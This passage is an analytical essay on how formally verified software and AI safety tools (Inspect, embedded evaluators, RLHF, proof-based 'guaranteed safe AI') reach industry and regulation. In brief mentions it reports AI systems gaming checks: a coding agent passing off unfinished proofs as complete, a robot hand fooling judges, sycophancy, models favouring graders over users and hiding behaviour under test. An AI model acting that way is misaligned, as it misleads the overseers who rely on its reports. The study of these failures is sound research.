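Fisher and colleagues hoped that military tenders would start to require proofs, and that contractors would then learn to supply them and use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. *DARPA's HACMS Program* notes that Congress told the Department of Defense to study the HACMS tools, but a study is a much weaker incentive than a purchase requirement.

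Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, kept working on the methods. In April 2017 it won another DARPA contract to apply them to US Navy programmes, as Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports. It later led CASE, a DARPA programme for designing security into systems from the start. DARPA paid for both projects, so they don't show that the company would have continued with its own money.

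The armed forces have been slow to use the results. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) calls the successes since HACMS "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". This admission is telling because all three authors work with DARPA and want the Army to use formal methods more widely.

### Proved cipher code in browsers

Browser makers adopted proved code much more readily, because they could replace a few functions without redesigning anything else.

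One of these functions multiplies very large numbers for Curve25519, a common elliptic-curve method, and keeps only the remainder after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Ordinary division would be slow, so programmers use a shortcut that also works for division by 97, which is 100 − 3. The number 1,234 is 12 hundreds plus 34. Each hundred leaves a remainder of 3, so the remainder of 1,234 is 12 × 3 + 34 = 70. In the Curve25519 calculation, each 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 in the same way.

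Processors usually handle 64 bits at a time, so the program must split each number into pieces and carry digits between them. Fast code postpones some of the carries. A mistake might affect so few inputs that random tests would almost never find it, but an attacker might be able to construct one of those inputs. The specification, by contrast, is a single equation requiring the output to equal the remainder of the product.

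Fiat-Crypto, developed at MIT, generates code for this arithmetic for a chosen prime and type of processor, along with a proof that the code is correct. HACL*, a library from INRIA, Microsoft Research and other partners, covers whole ciphers. Its developers write them in F*, a language for proving programs, and translate the result into C. They prove that the code is correct and free of memory errors, and that secret values don't affect which instructions it runs or which memory addresses it uses. This last proof rules out some common timing leaks.

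Mozilla put HACL*'s Curve25519 code into Firefox in November 2017. Google added Fiat-Crypto's arithmetic to BoringSSL, the encryption library in Chrome, in 2018. The new functions had the same inputs and outputs as the old ones, so nobody had to change the rest of the browser. On 64-bit computers, Mozilla's new code was about 20 percent faster than the code it replaced, and Fiat-Crypto's was about as fast as good handwritten C. In 2025 Python's developers finished replacing the language's built-in hash functions with HACL* code.

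Honeywell had to ask customers to pay extra for a proved system. The browser makers got their proofs free from researchers, and their users gave up no speed or features. But the proofs show only that the code implements the cryptography correctly. If Valsorda is right that Curve25519 and P-256 are weak, a proved implementation of either will be weak too.

### The price of a line

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. At 220 working days a year, each person verified about two lines of C per day. In 1987, specialists had estimated a rate of two to six lines a day, using the Encrypted Packet Interface as a benchmark, so the rate had apparently not improved in more than 20 years.

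However, about nine of the 20 person-years went into research, general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using the same methods could prove a similar new kernel in six person-years.

| What the figure includes | Person-years | Lines of C per working day |
|---|---|---|
| The proof, tools and research | 20 | 2.0 |
| The seL4 proof alone | 11 | 3.6 |
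| Estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 | 6.6 |

Counting only the 7,500 lines the proof covered would lower each rate by 14 percent. Even the estimate for a new kernel is therefore close to the top of the old range. The main improvement was in what researchers could prove. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's C code does, including its use of pointers, which had been a serious obstacle in the 1970s.

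The main problem is how much proof the code needs, rather than how slowly people write it. The seL4 team produced about 45 lines of proof per person per day, which would be a respectable rate for ordinary code, but each line of C needed about 23 lines of proof. The ratio was higher in another project that Fisher and colleagues describe, where 407 lines of cipher code needed 14,400 lines of proof.

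The team argued that seL4 was still a bargain. NICTA (2009) put its cost at $6 million, or about $690 a line, and estimated that certifying it at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria would cost $87 million. That estimate assumes $10,000 a line, but Trustworthy Systems uses $1,000 a line, which gives $8.7 million and makes the proved kernel only about 30 percent cheaper.

Changing proved code requires further proof work. Adding a simple new request to seL4 took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. A new way of replying to messages changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. A company that updates its software every week could not make many changes like that.

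Reusing a proof is one way to reduce the work of verification. To make this easier, DARPA's PROVERS programme is developing tools to help ordinary engineers design software that is easy to prove, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports an early result from Collins Aerospace, which ran its drone-coordination software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission. Two of its applications had to run outside seL4 because multicore support was unfinished. Collins could isolate the drone software without another kernel proof, although nobody proved anything about the drone software itself.

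### What AI changes

Language models could reduce the cost of writing new proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that they will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He thinks most companies avoid it because proofs cost more than the bugs they would prevent. Language models are getting better at writing proofs, and their mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He also expects demand to grow, since people will want a way to trust AI-written code without reading it all.

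Results from Vericoding, a September 2025 benchmark, support the first part of this forecast. The benchmark tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of problems in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust), and 27 percent in the proof assistant Lean. Each language had different problems, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Dafny's automatic solver leaves less of the proof for the model to write. Most of the problems were also much smaller than a kernel.

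Philipp's project with AI coding agents is closer to everyday engineering, but its SSH proofs covered much less than the seL4 proof does. A fair cost comparison would also include the time people spent checking the code that the agents exempted from proof.

A proof checker also can't protect users who ignore its reports. Isabelle's "sorry" command, which marks a proof as unfinished, helped the seL4 team organise its work because everyone knew how many remained. One of Philipp's agents misused a similar feature to pass off unfinished proofs as complete. Someone therefore needs to check which assumptions an AI-written proof relies on before accepting it, though software can do much of this automatically.

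Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its Safeguarded AI programme because of the pace of AI progress. The programme, first described in early 2024, aimed to build support for letting powerful AI act only through "gatekeepers", systems that would check its actions against mathematical safety guarantees. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, explains that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools that AI agents and people can use to write and check proofs.

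Ammann argues that checking software has not kept pace with writing it. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. Proving that many lines would take one person about 20 years at the rate of the seL4 proof alone. The comparison is crude, because few users need a bioinformatics toolkit proved as thoroughly as an operating-system kernel, but it shows why ARIA wants AI to write proofs as well as code.

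### Are specifications the next bottleneck?

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will still have to decide what to prove. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a proof can't guarantee that a program does what users want, because the program will share any bugs in its specification. But they pointed out that seL4's abstract specification uses simpler concepts than the C code and is a third of its size when both are written in the same notation.

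The abstract specification also took far less work than the seL4 proof. The team spent about four person-months writing the specification, about 3 percent of the 11 person-years it spent on the proof. If AI had written the whole proof, the remaining human work would have been much closer to that of an ordinary software project. This supports Kleppmann's reply that moving the difficulty from proofs to specifications is still progress.

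Researchers can also check a long specification by proving that it satisfies a shorter one. The proof that seL4 stops programs from changing data without permission would have failed if any rule in the abstract specification had allowed such changes. For many systems, a few short requirements may be enough. Byron Cook of AWS gave two examples on The Cognitive Revolution: a system should never log passwords or other credentials, and it should encrypt all stored data.

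Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate between formal specifications and English, and thinks the risk of losing details is manageable. Amster and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because their best method misjudged roughly one specification in ten. A method with that error rate would help a human reviewer but could not replace one on a component that millions of people depend on.

The objection is weakest for components with short specifications. A compiler's machine code must do what the source program specifies, and a cipher function must match its equation. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can define a correct microkernel so briefly. A company's billing system may be even harder to specify, because its rules keep changing and departments may disagree about them. Cheaper proofs will therefore probably help compilers and cipher libraries sooner than billing systems.

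Specifications could also get worse if people stop paying attention to them once AI writes the proofs. The first stage of the seL4 proof led the team to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half dealt with bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The people doing the proof discussed changes with the kernel's designers. An AI agent might instead weaken a requirement until its proof succeeds, so someone who understands the system should approve every change to the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

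## How safety tools reach AI developers, compared with the earlier routes

AI developers test their models, invite people to attack them, train them on human judgements and monitor what they do, but seldom try to prove that they are safe. The tools for this work reach developers by routes similar to the earlier ones, including free software, outside examination, regulation and the threat of a costly failure.

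### Inspect, a free tool from a government

In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, an open-source program for testing language models. A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver gives each task to the model and can let it use tools, such as a command line. The scorer marks the result by comparing it with the right answer or by having another model grade it.

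For example, a test of hacking skill might use a dataset that describes a computer with a secret phrase in a protected file. The solver gives the model a command line on an isolated copy of that computer, and the scorer checks whether the model reports the phrase. To test a different model, the user changes one setting.

The institute itself uses Inspect to test new models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adopted it in late 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, switched from its own software to Inspect. METR has also released Hawk, an open-source platform for running huge numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and reports that at least one government unit uses it (METR, 2026).

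The model checker SMV, which was also free and easy for outsiders to use, spread among chip designers in a similar way. But SMV could prove that a circuit had a property, whereas Inspect measures how often a model passes a chosen set of tests. A good score may mean only that the tests were easy. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which a circuit cannot do.

Shared software doesn't make results comparable, either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a talk by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Solaiman said that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two teams could therefore get different scores from the same model on the same dataset if they wrote different solvers.

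### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which happened much earlier in development than such tests do. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the argument.

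In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
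| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what belongs in those categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for any non-public information |
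| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can't use what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, the company lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks.

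OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce, which is taking no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

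In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

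The other two groups are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

Redactions prevent readers from checking the reasoning behind an earlier METR assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

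This is much more like the Orange Book's evaluations than the open attacks that ciphers face before adoption. The NSA's centre also examined confidential designs and published a verdict, but it used published criteria, and vendors could not choose their evaluators.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison of METR with bank examiners because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, METR has too few staff, and some of them have close friends at AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but those terms give METR no power over the company.

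METR has nevertheless been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of a risk report. The evaluators can evidently form their own judgement and influence what a company says, but they can't block the release of a model the way an aviation regulator can ground an airliner.

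### What the rules require

Three sets of rules now call for evidence of safety from AI developers. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

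The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to the largest developers.

| | White House Accord | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Binding |
| Tests and monitoring | Minimum standards for internal controls still to come | Up-to-date evaluations of the most capable models, and monitoring after release | No particular test; developers must publish their own safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
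| Outside evaluators | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Required for the most capable models, with exceptions | Optional; developers must disclose their role |
| Incidents | — | Report serious ones to the authorities | Report critical ones to the state |

The EU code creates the most direct demand for tools, because a company can't evaluate and monitor a model without them. SB 53 mostly creates a demand for documents. A company could satisfy it with weak tests if it described them honestly, though critics could then point out the weaknesses. The Accord asks for auditors a month before it has standards for them to apply. The NSA's centre also opened before it had criteria, but it issued no ratings until it had published them.

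In aviation, a proof can pay for itself by replacing compulsory tests. AI developers have no comparable set of tests to replace, so a more thorough evaluation adds to their costs, and it may reveal a reason to delay a release.

These rules also govern developers rather than purchases. A certificate like the one for FIPS 140 might suit an isolated environment for running agents, because the environment's job is easier to define than a model's. It would suit a whole model less well, for the same reason that the Orange Book had trouble with whole operating systems. A purchasing rule would help only if buyers enforced it, and military buyers often waived their security requirements.

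### Lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

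If the states win, OpenAI will have to pay for its product's failures, as Intel did in 1994. Intel's problem was simpler because everyone agreed on the right answer to a division, and a check of the chip's division table would have prevented the error. In the cases against OpenAI, the parties may dispute what the chatbot should have said and whether its words caused the harm. No available tool can rule out a harmful answer in every conversation.

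Lawsuits will also favour some tools over others. The claims against OpenAI give it a reason to invest in age checks, systems that detect users in distress, and records of what it tested. They give it much less reason to study whether a future model might escape its developers' control, since nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened. Litigation could even discourage testing if companies fear that plaintiffs will use the results against them. The disclosure rules partly counter this, because a company that must publish its risk assessments can't avoid making them.

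### From safety research to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, moved from safety research to a mass-market product faster than almost any method in this history. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily specify (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips of its movements and asking which looked more like a backflip. The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

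OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
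3. The first model practises on new requests and adjusts itself to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote after step 1.

If the reward model in step 2 gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). With scores of 3 and 1, the probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

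RLHF had an obvious commercial benefit. GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. People preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest RLHF model, step 3 used less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, that November.

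That was a little over five years after the 2017 paper, compared with 17 years from RSA to Netscape's licence. Commercial value probably explains most of the speed. RLHF made the product better for every user, whereas Honeywell's customers could not see a difference between a proved system and an unproved one. It also helped that the researchers worked at the company that sold the product, so nobody had to license the method or persuade a customer to try it.

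But commercial value did more to spread the method than to achieve its original aim. In the 2017 work, one simulated robot hand learned to satisfy the human judges by holding itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Language models have a similar fault. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on their preferences can reward flattery.

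Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured whatever the grader seemed to want over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A company has a strong reason to fix this when customers notice it, but a weaker one when the model has learned to hide it.

### Proving the infrastructure

Engineers may be able to prove that parts of the system around a model work correctly, even if nobody can prove that the model itself behaves well. RAND, where Willis Ware worked on the 1970 report about computer security, explored this idea in *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (June 2026), a study that drew on 23 experts. Suitable parts include the kernel that separates one agent from another, the code that controls who can copy a model, and the encryption that protects the model in transit.

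The obvious precedent is the HACMS helicopter, where the formally verified seL4 kernel kept attackers from getting beyond the camera software. The same kernel could confine an AI agent, however clever, as long as the assumptions behind its proof held.

However, an agent is harder to confine usefully than a camera. The camera software only needed to send pictures and a few simple messages. A coding agent needs to write programs that other people will run, and an assistant may need access to email and a bank account. The kernel can block an agent from channels it has no permission to use, but it can't detect whether a permitted message contains a harmful program or a lie. Machine learning also depends on large libraries and graphics processor drivers that change often, and changing formally verified code takes a lot of work.

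### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from the infrastructure to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a combination of three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
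- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven limit on the probability that it won't.

Under the proposal, an untrusted AI could submit a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof before allowing the plan to go ahead. The proposal therefore doesn't necessarily require anyone to prove things about the billions of numbers inside a neural network. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with this idea.

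The main dispute is about the world model and the specification. Suppose an AI system controls a machine that makes DNA, and the specification is that the machine must never make anything harmful to people. To prove this, engineers would need a world model of human biology, and biologists don't have a complete set of rules for building one. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made an early case for provably safe systems in 2023, suggest the simpler requirement that the machine make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software meets this requirement. But biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof would hold even if they included a harmful sequence by mistake.

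Critics add that even a purely digital world is too large to model. A program that sends only ordinary requests might still trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, a proof would have to include an accurate description of every system the program might contact. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier than proving that it can never cause harm elsewhere.

Defenders of the approach answer that engineers only have to verify the systems they build, which they can design to be easy to verify, as seL4's developers did, and that AI may make the proofs much easier to produce. They also argue that powerful AI systems will search for every weakness in the software people depend on, so testing for known weaknesses won't be enough.

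The defenders are right about kernels, ciphers and machines with a short list of permitted actions, where engineers can state the requirement precisely and know the operating environment well. But the critics are right about a general-purpose assistant that talks to people and acts on the internet, because nothing in the history of formal verification suggests that anyone could write an adequate specification for one, and making proofs easier to produce would not remove that problem.

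### Safety without a specification

This lack of a specification affects ordinary evaluation as well as proof. Engineers of railways and nuclear plants often write a safety case, an argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the traditional version does not suit AI. The traditional version assumes that engineers design a system to precise requirements, understand its parts and know how it can fail. AI developers instead train a model on a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards.

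Lee and colleagues also point out that evaluators often have no correct answer to compare with, so they ask whether the AI is at least as safe as whatever it replaces. This standard is weaker than RATP's requirement that two trains never occupy the same section of track at the same time. Comparing the AI with the old system may also mislead if nobody measured how safe the old system was.

Cotra (2026) thinks, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants outside researchers to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, and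 outsiders could judge how well the evaluators did their job.

The Orange Book's history supports this caution. The book was at least based on Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, yet vendors still spent years disputing what its requirements meant. An AI auditor whose standard is "acceptable risk" will probably face more such disputes. Redactions like those in METR's November report would make them harder to settle, because outsiders would not see the evidence behind each ruling.

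### Models that change during the evaluation

METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Orange Book evaluations took longer, but operating systems changed more slowly, and a new version usually shared most of its code with the one evaluated. A new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked.

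Companies that build products on someone else's model also can't freeze the version that passed the assessment because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may change the model without warning. New versions have always caused trouble under FIPS 140 too, but there the vendor at least decides when to issue them.

Automated tests can keep up with new models more easily than human judgement can. A company can run an Inspect dataset on a new model as soon as it exists, whereas Orange Book evaluations could never be done that quickly because they relied on stacks of design documents. Deciding what the results mean and whether the tests are still hard enough takes longer. Embedding assessors during development should help, because developers can still change the model easily at that stage. Facebook's programmers fixed more bugs for much the same reason when the reports arrived during code review.

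### The same firms own the product and the tools

When Diffie and Hellman published their ideas, anyone who knew enough mathematics could examine them. To examine the most advanced AI models, researchers need permission from the companies that own them. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors, far beyond any university's budget. It also reports that safety research has moved into companies and a small group of non-profits.

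The companies also influence what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people started. The non-profits have more freedom, but many of their staff came from the companies and share the same funders and friends. Transformer is itself part of the community its article criticises, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest donors to AI safety.

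Intel also built its own verification tools and kept many of its methods private. But several chip makers faced the same problem, so independent vendors such as Cadence could sell tools to all of them. A similar market may develop for AI safety tools. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which suggests that outside tools like Goodfire's have commercial value. Mowshowitz, citing *The Information*, writes that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own.

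Such a purchase would not necessarily be bad for safety. Infer was used on far more code after Facebook bought the start-up that made it. But Facebook released Infer as open source, and a bug finder doesn't help competitors much. A tool that shows how a model works might also help its owner make the next model more capable, so the owner would have a reason to keep the tool secret.

### A lawyer's view of security standards

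In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study published by Microsoft, Stewart Baker writes that setting standards and testing products against them is still the closest thing to an answer in computer security. But he calls the approach "at best a partial success" after 60 years. He attributes many of its failures to politics, which he saw from the government's side as the NSA's general counsel during the dispute over the Clipper chip. He expects AI standards to succeed and fail in similar ways.

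The Orange Book was a partial success, but standards and testing have worked much better in aviation. Aircraft engineers mostly guard against accidents and security engineers against opponents, but AI safety involves both. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice resembles a faulty product, while a model that recognises tests and hides its behaviour is closer to an opponent. Standards will probably do more to reduce bad advice than to stop a model from hiding its behaviour.

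### The missing failures

The history gives too favourable a picture of how research reaches industry, because people write papers about tools that worked and companies publicise them. Many of the figures for B, SPARK, seL4 and Amazon's tools come from people who developed or sold them. Failed projects usually leave fewer records. The VAX security kernel is well documented partly because Lipner, who cancelled it, later wrote about it. Most of Galois' sales calls ended without a project, and no history records what those clients did instead.

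Estimates of delay have the same bias. Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years covers only technologies that became ready for wide use. So neither that average nor the five years RLHF took is a reliable forecast for a new safety tool, which may be more likely never to reach industry.

The record of AI safety tools is probably even less complete. Outsiders can see who uses Inspect, but they seldom learn about monitoring systems that companies built and abandoned, or assessments that never began because the company and the assessor could not agree on access.
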